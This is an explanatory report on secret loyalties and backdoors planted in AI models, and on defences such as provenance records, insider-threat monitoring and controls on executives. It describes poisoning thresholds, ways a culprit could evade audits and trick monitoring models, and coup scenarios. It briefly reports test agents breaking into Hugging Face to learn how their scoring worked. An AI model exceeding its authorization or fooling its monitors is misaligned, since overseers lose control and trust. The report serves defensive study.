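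At the first three levels, the auditors had no confirmed detections in 1,350 answers, 30 for each combination of method, model and level. Once they knew the politician, their most successful method was asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which led to detection in 17% of answers.

An auditor can ask many times, so even a rate of 10% or 17% could be enough to expose the loyalty. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of revealing it, 30 answers would have about a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. But the researchers confirmed each detection by comparing it with the behaviour they had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't know. In models where the planted material made up a smaller share of the training data, no method revealed the loyalty in more than one answer in 30, even with the politician's name.

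Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds test conversations with a model. At the first three levels, it couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. At the fifth level, human readers saw the planted behaviour in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three loyal models, but they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest untampered model. An auditor without an untampered model for comparison could easily mistake an ordinary model for a loyal one.

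Searching the training data worked better. The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each conversation was from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 |
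| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

The counts are tiny, and the last row is based on a single hit. Overall, the monitor gave its top rating to nine of about 22 poisoned conversations (roughly 41%) and six of about 278 clean ones (roughly 2%).

If it did equally well on the tax dataset, which has 100 poisoned conversations among 40,000, it would flag about 41 of the poisoned ones and about 860 harmless ones. At ten seconds each, a person could check these in about two and a half hours, compared with 111 hours for the whole dataset. Even if the real figures were several times worse, this would beat reading 200 conversations at random.

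The test was probably easy, since encouragement to commit violence stands out among ordinary chats. Harmful training data can also look innocuous, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade this kind of monitoring entirely. Once investigators suspect something, they can use a provenance record to see whose other contributions to examine, though the record can't show what innocuous-looking data will teach a model.

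### How little poison may be enough

Even 3.125% is far more than a simple backdoor needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not.

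In this experiment, the success of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments that models process. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

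A monitor that works on a small post-training dataset would work poorly at that scale. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each has about 1,000 tokens. With the detection rates from the previous example, the monitor would find about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents and raise more than five million false alarms. The real number of false alarms could be much higher or lower because pre-training text is different from chat conversations, but nobody could read millions of flagged documents.

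Better filters give only limited protection against poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text from a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. An attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much text to get the same amount through, but that would still be only about 0.0003% of the dataset.

The figure of 250 has important limits. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced models.

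A secret loyalty probably takes more planted examples than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger found that theirs needed many times more in a model of the same size. This is mildly good news for defenders, because a more complex loyalty may leave more evidence in the data.

Anthropic, which took part in the poisoning study, argues that data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. The defender can inspect the dataset only if the company has kept it. The advantage is also weaker against an insider who can see how the company inspects its data and design the text to pass.

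### Testing for loyalty name by name

In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors made some progress when they knew the politician but not the circumstances, and none when they knew only the circumstances. A list of plausible principals, which Banerjee puts at about 25 names or at most 2,000, could therefore be very useful. Nobody could make a comparable list of accidental goals, because training might produce almost anything.

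Knowing the name also helps the auditor design the test. If the suspected principal is a foreign minister, the auditor can give the model realistic tasks where the minister's interests conflict with the user's, such as summarizing evidence for sanctions. The auditor should repeat the test with other names, since a model might favour anyone in that position. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the five text-based methods, using both the politician and the circumstances, they recorded loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the true principal and 4% to 8% for four alternatives. Provenance could provide another comparison, because a company that keeps its checkpoints can run the same test on a version from before the suspicious data arrived.

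But the number of tests grows quickly. If each of 25 names needs testing in 40 situations, with 20 automated conversations each time, the total is 20,000 conversations. With 2,000 names, it is 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately broad set of possibilities, and suggest that auditors start with the most likely ones. Situations are harder to list than names, because a company knows who its employees are, but a loyalty might appear only in negotiations over one particular treaty.

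A more serious objection is that a competent culprit will prepare for such tests. An insider with a copy of the audit could run it privately and keep adjusting the model until it passes. Forethought's note treats this as an open research question and suggests keeping some details of the audits and data filters from most staff. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filters among several teams so that few people understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this lowers productivity and gives more power to those few people. This secrecy also doesn't protect against a culprit on the audit team, or an executive who can ask that team for its tests.

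The defender can respond by testing later. A culprit can prepare for the tests that exist when the model is trained, but can only guess at those that researchers will invent the following year. If the company has kept the weights and the data, it can run new tests on old models, and the culprit cannot go back and improve the disguise. This is a good reason to keep both, though the model may already have done damage by the time a later test exposes it.

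### What the records cost

Published estimates of the resources required contain few numbers. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving every detail of a training run would create major storage bottlenecks, but give no figures.

The table roughly estimates storage for their example of a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. It assumes 4 bytes per token, 2 bytes per parameter and a price of $20 per terabyte per month. It also assumes that the model processes 50 million tokens per training step, which makes 2 million steps.

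| What the company keeps | Size in terabytes | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and source details for 100 billion documents, at 250 bytes each | 25 | $6,000 |
| All the training text | 400 | $96,000 |
| 1,000 checkpoints | 10,000 | $2.4 million |
| The weights after every training step | 20 million | $4.8 billion |

Images, video and discarded raw data would raise the second figure considerably. Even so, keeping the training text and a reasonable number of checkpoints looks cheap for a company that can afford to train such a model, though saving the weights at every step does not. Hashing is also a minor expense, since a single processor core working at one gigabyte per second could hash all the training text in less than five days.

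Engineering probably costs much more than storage, but neither Banerjee and Aarne nor Anthropic gives a figure. If the work took 30 engineers a year at $500,000 each, it would cost $15 million, though the true cost could be several times higher or lower. The work is difficult because data reaches a training run by many routes, including scripts that researchers write for a single experiment, and all of it has to pass through the recording system. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives scores, much of the data doesn't exist until the run begins, so the record has to include the tasks, the scoring code and the model's attempts.

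The effect on research is the least certain drawback. Researchers would have less freedom to try a new dataset the day they find it. Stricter isolation would disrupt their work more, and Anthropic reported in May 2026 that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Waiting is also risky, because a company can't reconstruct records it never made. Forethought's note suggests that if defenders need all the training data, companies may have to start building the recording systems well before the danger arrives.

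Keeping everything can also conflict with privacy law. People in the European Union can, in many circumstances, require a company to erase their personal data, which is difficult if the data is on a write-once drive. The company could erase the text and keep its hash, but auditors can't search a hash for signs of tampering.

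## Watching employees and the AI agents they direct

Investigators can use a provenance record to identify the engineer who added the tax data, but they need a reason to check it. Governments and companies run insider-threat programmes to look for warning signs early. They limit what each employee can access, monitor how employees use that access and investigate anything unusual.

### How an insider-threat programme works

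President Obama ordered every US executive agency with access to classified information to set up such a programme, and the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) set out what the programmes should include. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) covers the main parts, including a senior official in charge, staff training, monitoring of computer networks, and analysis of the results.

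An AI company could copy most of this. It would vet people before giving them access to training data or weights, and vet them again periodically, because a foreign intelligence service may recruit someone years after the company hired them.

It would also apply least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their current job requires and lose it when the job changes. A criminal case in Beijing shows what can happen when a company fails to remove old access. According to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a company told an engineer's department three times in the summer of 2024 to move its files off a group of servers it was about to lose access to. The engineer's old password still worked in September, and he used it to log in and delete a directory belonging to another department. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, by which time the company had lost 89 terabytes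 of data, including training material and models. Someone with the same access could have edited the files instead, leaving no missing data for staff to notice.

According to ODNI (2021), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, the US minimum standards require agencies to monitor activity on all classified networks, tell users about the monitoring through on-screen notices, and get signed agreements from everyone with a clearance. Agencies must also limit who can see the monitoring methods and results, which protects employees' privacy and makes it harder for a culprit to learn what the monitors are looking for.

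Software then compares each person's activity with what is normal for their job. If the tax engineer starts copying checkpoints at night, or opens data filters that another team maintains, the software raises an alarm. An analyst weighs the alarm with non-technical information, such as a dispute with a manager. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes January 2026 advice from the US government that people from several specialisms should share this work. At an AI company, one of them would need to know enough about model training to tell sabotage from an unusual experiment.

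If the suspicion holds up, the company suspends the person's access, preserves the evidence and chooses a sanction, which can range from a warning to a lawsuit or a report to the police.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes the company's statement that he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* describes an internal notice that attributed the interference to his dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources.

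The people involved disagree about how much the former intern, Tian Keyu, did. He said in a podcast in October 2026 that he had stopped or stalled another intern's programs by hand about five times in ten days, because of how that intern treated others. ByteDance's lawsuit alleged tampering in June and July 2024, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Former colleagues wrote in a document, reported in 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), that the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, one of them a large video-generation model.

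The colleagues' document also gives the only detailed account of the discovery. The team had spent May to July rerunning failed training jobs, without knowing whether the hardware, the data or the code was at fault. According to the document, Tian attended some of the meetings about the problem. On 30 July, a team member happened to find altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. A day later, the team found suspicious code in Tian's directory.

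If this account is right, nobody knew for months which machine's logs to read, but once someone read the right ones, they had a suspect almost at once. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, cites a local report that ByteDance's machine-learning specialists could not find the cause either. A hidden objective would be harder to notice than this sabotage. The team investigated because its training jobs kept failing, but someone planting a secret loyalty would want the training to go well.

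The document also alleges that Tian let colleagues test PixArt, a model anyone could download, while presenting it as his project's new image model. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded when 凤凰网 published the allegation. If the allegation is true, the incident resembles a model swap, and comparing the hash of the model in service with that of the project's own checkpoint would have exposed it.

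Nobody has published a reliable figure for the damage. Rumours put it at tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 AI chips, but ByteDance called those figures exaggerated. The company sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, but the court rejected that claim and awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. ByteDance's appeal was pending in October 2026.

An unnamed industry source told Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, that ByteDance had failed to isolate permissions, so people could reach systems they didn't need. The source thought real-time monitoring could catch this kind of abuse but would take a lot of money and coordination between departments.

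### Twenty false alarms for two culprits

Another problem with monitoring everyone is that almost everyone is innocent. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees are malicious, the same 0.1% rate as in the earlier example about approvals. The company's software flags 90% of malicious employees and 1% of honest ones.

On average, the software will flag 90% of the 2 guilty people, or 1.8, and 1% of the 1,998 innocent ones, or about 20. Only 1.8 of the 21.8 people flagged, or about 8%, are guilty. A manager who hears that the software is "99% accurate on honest staff" could easily assume that a flagged employee is almost certainly guilty, when the odds are about eleven to one that the person is innocent.

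The company can improve these odds by monitoring fewer people or by running a second check on the alarms. The figures in the table depend on both culprits being among the 200 people who can change the training data. They also depend on the second check catching 90% of the guilty, wrongly implicating 5% of the innocent, and erring independently of the first.

| Who the company monitors | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
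|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000, one check | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| All 2,000, two checks | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62% |
| The 200 with write access, one check | 1.8 | 2.0 | 48% |
| The 200 with write access, two checks | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |

Restricting access helps a great deal, as it did with approvals, because the company can watch employees outside the 200 less closely. It can't ignore them, since one of them could still steal a colleague's password.

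The accuracy figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because few known culprits are available to test the software on. A company could ask trusted employees to attempt harmless tampering and count how many of them the software flags. But this would probably overstate the software's accuracy, since the testers would try only the tricks they could think of.

False alarms also accumulate. If the company runs the single check on all its staff every month, and each month's errors are independent, it will wrongly flag people about 240 times in a year, affecting about 227 different people. At 20 hours per alarm, the investigations will take 4,800 hours, enough work for two or three full-time investigators.

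Investigations are also hard on the people investigated. Most of them will have done nothing worse than work odd hours or open an unfamiliar file, but an investigator may read their messages and ask their manager about them. If colleagues hear about this, they may become less willing to report real suspicions, for fear of putting an innocent person through the same thing. Researchers who study hidden objectives are especially likely to trigger alerts, because they make poisoned datasets and disloyal models as part of their work.

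### Reading what staff tell their agents

A search for odd behaviour will always catch many honest people. A more specific target would help, such as the plain-language message that Banerjee expects a culprit to send to an AI research agent. He thinks culprits will wait until agents can do AI research on their own, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

Searching for such messages should produce fewer false alarms than monitoring working hours or file access, since few honest employees ask an agent to make a model secretly favour a named politician. Those who do are mostly safety researchers, who could register their experiments in advance. A registered experiment would also be good cover for a real attack, so someone should check that its data and models stay out of the company's products.

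Banerjee says only that the culprit *probably* can't easily disguise the message. The culprit could try dividing the job into requests that each look innocent, such as asking one agent for a thousand conversations about trade policy, a second to pick out those most favourable to a certain minister, and a third to add a folder of "policy examples" to the training set. The monitor would then need to link requests made weeks apart, perhaps through different accounts. The culprit could also prepare the poisoned data with an openly available model on a private computer. The company would then see only an employee adding a file, and would have to rely on its data filters and provenance records.

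The argument also applies mainly to the first attack, because once a secretly loyal agent is training its successors, it may need no further instructions. The company should therefore keep conversations for years so that investigators can find the original request.

Someone has to read the conversations between employees and agents. If 2,000 employees each have 50 a day, reading all 100,000 at one minute each would keep more than 200 people busy full time. An AI model would have to read them first and pass a small number to human investigators. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, the investigators would get ten false alarms a day, which is manageable.

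But a culprit can attack the monitoring model too. An employee who can edit its instructions could make it ignore certain accounts, so changes to those instructions need the same two-person approval as changes to training data. A culprit might also hide text in a conversation that makes the monitor classify the conversation as harmless. Worst of all, the monitor may itself be secretly loyal. If the company uses its latest model to watch staff, and someone has already corrupted that model, it might miss the messages that would expose them.

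Banerjee suggests having models from different companies check one another's work. For conversation logs, this would mean showing a competitor's model the company's most confidential research. Running an openly available model on the company's own machines would avoid that, though it might be less capable. The company could also use an older model from before the suspected tampering. Whatever it uses, it should regularly slip fake malicious requests into the logs to see whether the monitor reports them, and have people read a random sample of the conversations the monitor marked as harmless.

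Investigators shouldn't review their own manager's conversations, and engineers who maintain the monitor shouldn't be able to delete its alarms. Someone in the company still needs the authority to open the chief executive's conversations.

### Agents as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organizations should treat AI models as possible insiders in their own right. Under US policy, the two main tests for an insider risk are authorized access and actions that could cause harm, intended or not. A model that can read secret files and act on a network can meet both. But many existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover AI models.

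The memo is about governments that use AI, but its argument applies at least as well to the companies that build it, where agents work on the next generation of models. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The second figure is less certain because Anthropic used its own models to estimate it. Even so, a programme that watches only employees now misses much of the activity it was set up to watch.

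There is also evidence that agents can go beyond what people have authorized. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Someone looking for employees who give malicious orders would probably not have anticipated this attack.

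Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models for misconduct in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if both fail. An AI company needs much the same controls against its human insiders. For example, an agent that needs approval to add training data can't add it solely on a rogue employee's orders or for its own reasons. Logs of the agent's actions help investigators in both cases. Because the controls address both risks, their cost is easier to justify, and a company that trusts its staff still has reason to pay for them.

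The memo goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A company can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, which it can't do with an engineer. But copies of one model may all share the same fault, so having one copy approve another's work gives less protection than having two people do it. It's also unclear whether the threat of punishment would deter a model.

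### When the threat of punishment works

The company can catch and punish a person who plants a hidden goal in an AI. Let *G* be what the person expects to gain from success, *L* what they would lose through punishment, and *p* the chance that the company catches them. If every attempt ends in either success or punishment, the attempt is worth making only when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. To deter them, the company therefore needs enough monitoring to raise *p* above *G*/(*G* + *L*).

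If an engineer values their career and freedom four times as much as the sabotage, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter them. So even mediocre monitoring can be worth having against ordinary employees, as long as they know it exists and believe they will be punished if caught.

The record on punishment is mixed. The engineer in the Beijing deletion case got five years and ten months in prison, but the trial court didn't sentence him until about 18 months after the deletion. In the meantime, he told an acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports a conviction for stealing AI secrets for China's benefit, which shows that prosecutors can win such cases when the crime is theft. Tian, by contrast, lost an internship and 500,000 yuan, but 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports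 that he has since raised nearly $30 million for a start-up. The penalty evidently didn't end his career, and other talented researchers may conclude that similar conduct wouldn't end theirs.

Punishment also requires identifying the right culprit. A hacker who uses an engineer's account risks little, and the engineer may take the blame. A foreign agent who can leave the country has less to lose than a local employee. If *L* is only a quarter of *G*, the chance of capture has to exceed 80% to deter the agent. The government behind the agent is even harder to punish, although Banerjee points out that exposing it makes another attempt more difficult.

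Deterrence is weakest against people who expect a secretly loyal model to give them decisive power, such as control of a government. If they value that power a hundred times as much as their career and freedom, the chance of capture has to exceed 99% to deter them, and no monitoring described here comes close to that. They may also expect success to protect them from prosecution. The prospect of being caught afterwards would then not deter them, and the company would have to stop them before the model went into use.

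## When the people planting the objective run the company

People who already run an AI company are probably the most likely to expect a secretly loyal model to give them decisive power, and the company's safeguards constrain them least. They appoint the staff who approve changes, keep the logs and investigate employees suspected of wrongdoing. Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They call it management override, which means that senior people use their authority to bypass or suspend controls that bind everyone else.

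### What auditors do about management override

COSO, a US committee whose framework many companies use to design their internal controls, defines management override as overruling prescribed procedures for illegitimate purposes, whether for personal gain or to make the organization look more successful or compliant than it is. If a chief executive overrules a procedure for a legitimate reason, such as letting a warehouse ship medicine without the usual paperwork during a flood, accountants call it intervention and expect the company to document it.

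When managers override controls, the fraud is harder to find than ordinary employee fraud because the controls may appear to be working. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud in company audits, requires auditors to consider that managers may order employees to make false entries or ask them to help.

Many other countries use IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk in every company, however trustworthy the managers seem, because nobody can predict how managers will do it. Auditors must always test individual entries in the books, especially those made at the end of the period, and check that the list of entries they received is complete. They must also look for large, unusual transactions with no clear business reason, and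 compare management's past estimates with what happened. They have to vary their tests so that managers can't prepare for them, and if they suspect management, they must tell the board.

An AI company's internal auditors could copy much of this. They could examine every dataset added in the last days before a release and ask why any unexplained training run took place. They would do so every year, whatever they thought of the chief executive.

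The PCAOB also tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. This falls between presuming rogue insiders and presuming a hostile company, but it is vulnerable to collusion. Auditors rarely authenticate the documents they receive, and if managers and employees work together, false evidence can persuade even a careful auditor.

### How authority defeats the safeguards

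A chief executive who wants to add 100 poisoned conversations to the tax dataset may be able to do it by giving an order and a plausible reason, without stealing a password or forging a signature.

| Safeguard | What the executive could order | Reason the staff might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Exempt one project, or choose both approvers | The customer's data is confidential |
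| Provenance log | Move the project to separate systems | A government contract requires isolation |
| Staff monitoring | Exclude senior people's accounts | Their messages contain legal advice |
| Model audit | Narrow the audit or shorten it | A competitor is about to launch |

These reasons are sometimes true, so an honest employee might well accept them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can also pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The log might record the exemption accurately, but that helps only if someone who can read it is willing to question the chief executive.

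### The case that leaders are the main threat

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders of AI projects are the most dangerous source of secret loyalties. They warn that once AI systems can do AI research better than people, a chief executive could order a workforce of obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems in government or the armed forces.

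One of their scenarios starts with an ordinary disagreement about product design. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but management argues successfully that this would reduce productivity. The system will later insert a secret loyalty if a leader tells it to, because doing so is not necessarily illegal. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the company makes the original decision.

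Banerjee, whose greatest concerns are company leaders and states, adds that leaders will be among the last people automation replaces, so they will still have access when most of the engineers have gone. He and Aarne think the temptation will be greatest during a sudden jump in what AI can do, when a leader might have a far more capable system than anyone outside the company.

This mostly doesn't conflict with Banerjee and Aarne's ranking of states as the most likely attackers. Their ranking concerns how likely each group is to tamper with a model at all, including through simple attacks that are already possible, while the argument about leaders concerns a sophisticated loyalty that could help someone seize power. Forethought acknowledges that putting such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult with the AI of 2025. The case for leaders as the main threat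 is therefore fairly weak before research is automated, and gets stronger as automation increases.

The concern that a company's leaders might plant a hidden objective rests on opportunity and motive, and there is no record of leaders having tried. Leaders clearly have the access, but that doesn't show how many of them would use it to plant one.

### What might hold a leader back

A chief executive who plants a hidden loyalty in the company's AI has a lot to lose. Exposure could destroy the company's reputation, drive away its staff and customers, and lead to lawsuits or criminal charges. Even if planting the loyalty broke no specific law, lying about it to investors or a government customer might be fraud.

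In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson gives more reasons a leader might hesitate. Employees might run tests the leader didn't anticipate or search the training records, and the stored weights could still be tested later. The leader could try to delete the weights and records, but wouldn't know in advance whether that would work. Davidson contrasts this with a president who openly demands that military AI systems obey presidential orders. The president has less need to hide anything, whereas a company has to hide the model's loyalty from everyone who examines it.

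The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggests another deterrent. A company that has taught a model to deceive other people should worry that the model is deceiving the company too. Davidson isn't convinced, because the company may have better tests than outsiders and may train the model to pass only the outsiders' tests. But he agrees that leaders who fear losing control of their AI would be slower to put it in charge of weapons.

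The leader also needs accomplices. Davidson thinks the ideal conspiracy would include both the team that shapes the model's behaviour and the team that tests it. If the tests were hidden from the first team, the precaution described earlier, the leader would have to recruit testers too, and any of them might talk.

The reliability of this last protection depends on how people behave when their employer asks them to hide something in software. Two well-documented cases give some idea.

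### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers realized that a new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides while satisfying the company's other requirements. They designed software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls up during a test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen put it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

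This resembles a backdoor, except that the trigger produced the good behaviour. Engineers called the software the "acoustic function", so a log entry about it might reveal little to a reader who didn't know what the name meant.

Some engineers objected and took the matter to a senior supervisor in the autumn of 2006, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. In a meeting that November, the supervisor decided to continue and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. The internal escalation process had brought the problem to someone with the authority to stop it, who approved it instead.

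Volkswagen kept the software secret for about nine years. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed emissions far above those in the laboratory but didn't identify the software. California's air regulator kept asking questions, and Volkswagen gave misleading technical explanations for more than a year. In August 2015, an employee defied instructions from superiors and told the regulator that the cars behaved differently in tests. By then, the regulator was refusing to approve the next year's models.

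Who knew is still partly in dispute. In October 2015, the head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that "a couple of software engineers" were responsible. Prosecutors later charged much more senior people, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until the scandal broke, has denied wrongdoing. According to the statement of facts, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi took part in deleting documents, so at least the cover-up involved many more people than a couple of engineers.

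The West Virginia researchers could run their own tests because anyone can rent a car, measure its exhaust and compare the result with the legal limit. Anyone can also question a public AI model, but there is no legal limit on loyalty to compare its answers with. Lamerton and Roger's auditors also found nothing by questioning models until they knew whom to ask about.

### FTX's exempt customer

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was an FTX customer. When other customers' losses used up their collateral, FTX's software closed their positions automatically. In July 2019, FTX added a setting called "allow negative", which let Alameda's balance fall below zero. FTX also exempted Alameda from the automatic closures and eventually gave it a credit line of about $65 billion. Alameda used these privileges to spend billions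 of dollars of other customers' money.

Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that Bankman-Fried told him and Nishad Singh, later the head of engineering, to create the setting. Bankman-Fried testified that he wanted to protect Alameda from accidental closures and didn't know how the engineers did it. A jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

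A rule requiring two people to approve each change would not have helped at FTX, because two of its most senior engineers were already involved. The company had few other controls. John Ray, who took over as chief executive when FTX went bankrupt, reported that many of its companies had never held a board meeting. Ray, who had managed the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.

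The exemption stayed hidden from customers for more than three years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that staff at LedgerX, a firm FTX had bought, found signs of Alameda's special treatment in the code months before the collapse. One of their leaders raised it with a superior and later lost her job. The exemption became public only after the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet in November 2022 and customers rushed to withdraw money that FTX didn't have.

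In both cases, a few engineers carried out the instruction and the internal controls failed to stop them. But these cases are not a fair sample. They are well documented because the schemes were exposed, and nobody can count the executives whose engineers refused or whose schemes are still secret.

### Grok and Musk's opinions

Investigators could eventually read the code that Volkswagen's engineers left, but training a model leaves no such code. This makes it harder to establish whether anyone intended an odd behaviour, such as Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views.

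In July 2025, Simon Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering, and the app displayed the search. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the response was very different. He found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to consult Musk, and thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

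xAI's explanation was similar. The company said Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but, knowing that xAI had made it, looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to match the company's views. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The evidence favours an accident. Changing the wording made a difference, as xAI's account would predict, and anyone secretly planting a loyalty would have little reason to make the model run a search that users could see. But that second reason holds only for a competent culprit. An employee might have added training examples that rewarded agreement with Musk without thinking about the search, or because a manager asked.

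Outsiders couldn't settle the question without the training data, the record of who added it and earlier checkpoints, and they had none of these. The new instruction didn't help them either, because it could suppress the behaviour whatever the cause, without changing what the model had learned. A better-hidden loyalty would leave outsiders with even less evidence, because there would be no visible search to make them suspicious.

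### Rules that bind executives

A company can make it harder for its leaders to override safeguards by changing what each person has the power to do. Forethought recommends security that holds against even the most senior executives. In practice, the chief executive would have no personal write access to training data or weights, and the software would enforce access limits regardless of rank.

Someone still has to be able to change the rules, and if the chief executive can order the security team to rewrite the approval software, the executive's lack of write access gives little protection. The company could require an independent board committee to approve any exemption, and have the software notify the committee when someone requests one. The committee would also need to control the appointment and dismissal of the heads of security and internal audit. The approval process would then have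 a signer whom the executive can't direct, which is needed to get below the 1% floor in the earlier calculation.

Federal law already requires something similar for company accounts, though not for the training of AI models. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, requires a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to hire and oversee the outside auditor and to set up a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously.

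A formally independent board with full legal authority over a chief executive may be unable to use it if employees and investors side with the executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute wasn't about a hidden objective, and the staff may have been right to support him. At a company where the founder holds most of the votes, the founder can also replace the directors.

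### What whistleblower laws cover

If the board can't or won't act, an employee may have to report the problem outside the company. Exit agreements can discourage this. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

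California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law for developers of the most advanced AI models to include whistleblower protections. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't have to include an officer or director whom the report accuses in the briefing.

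These protections are poorly suited to hidden objectives. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who notices 100 strange conversations in the tax data may not qualify. A model that quietly favours the chief executive's business interests would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, which under the act involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of a few kinds of incident. The employee might instead show that the company had broken its published safety framework, which the act requires large developers to follow. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who report lawbreaking, but planting a loyalty may not break any law.

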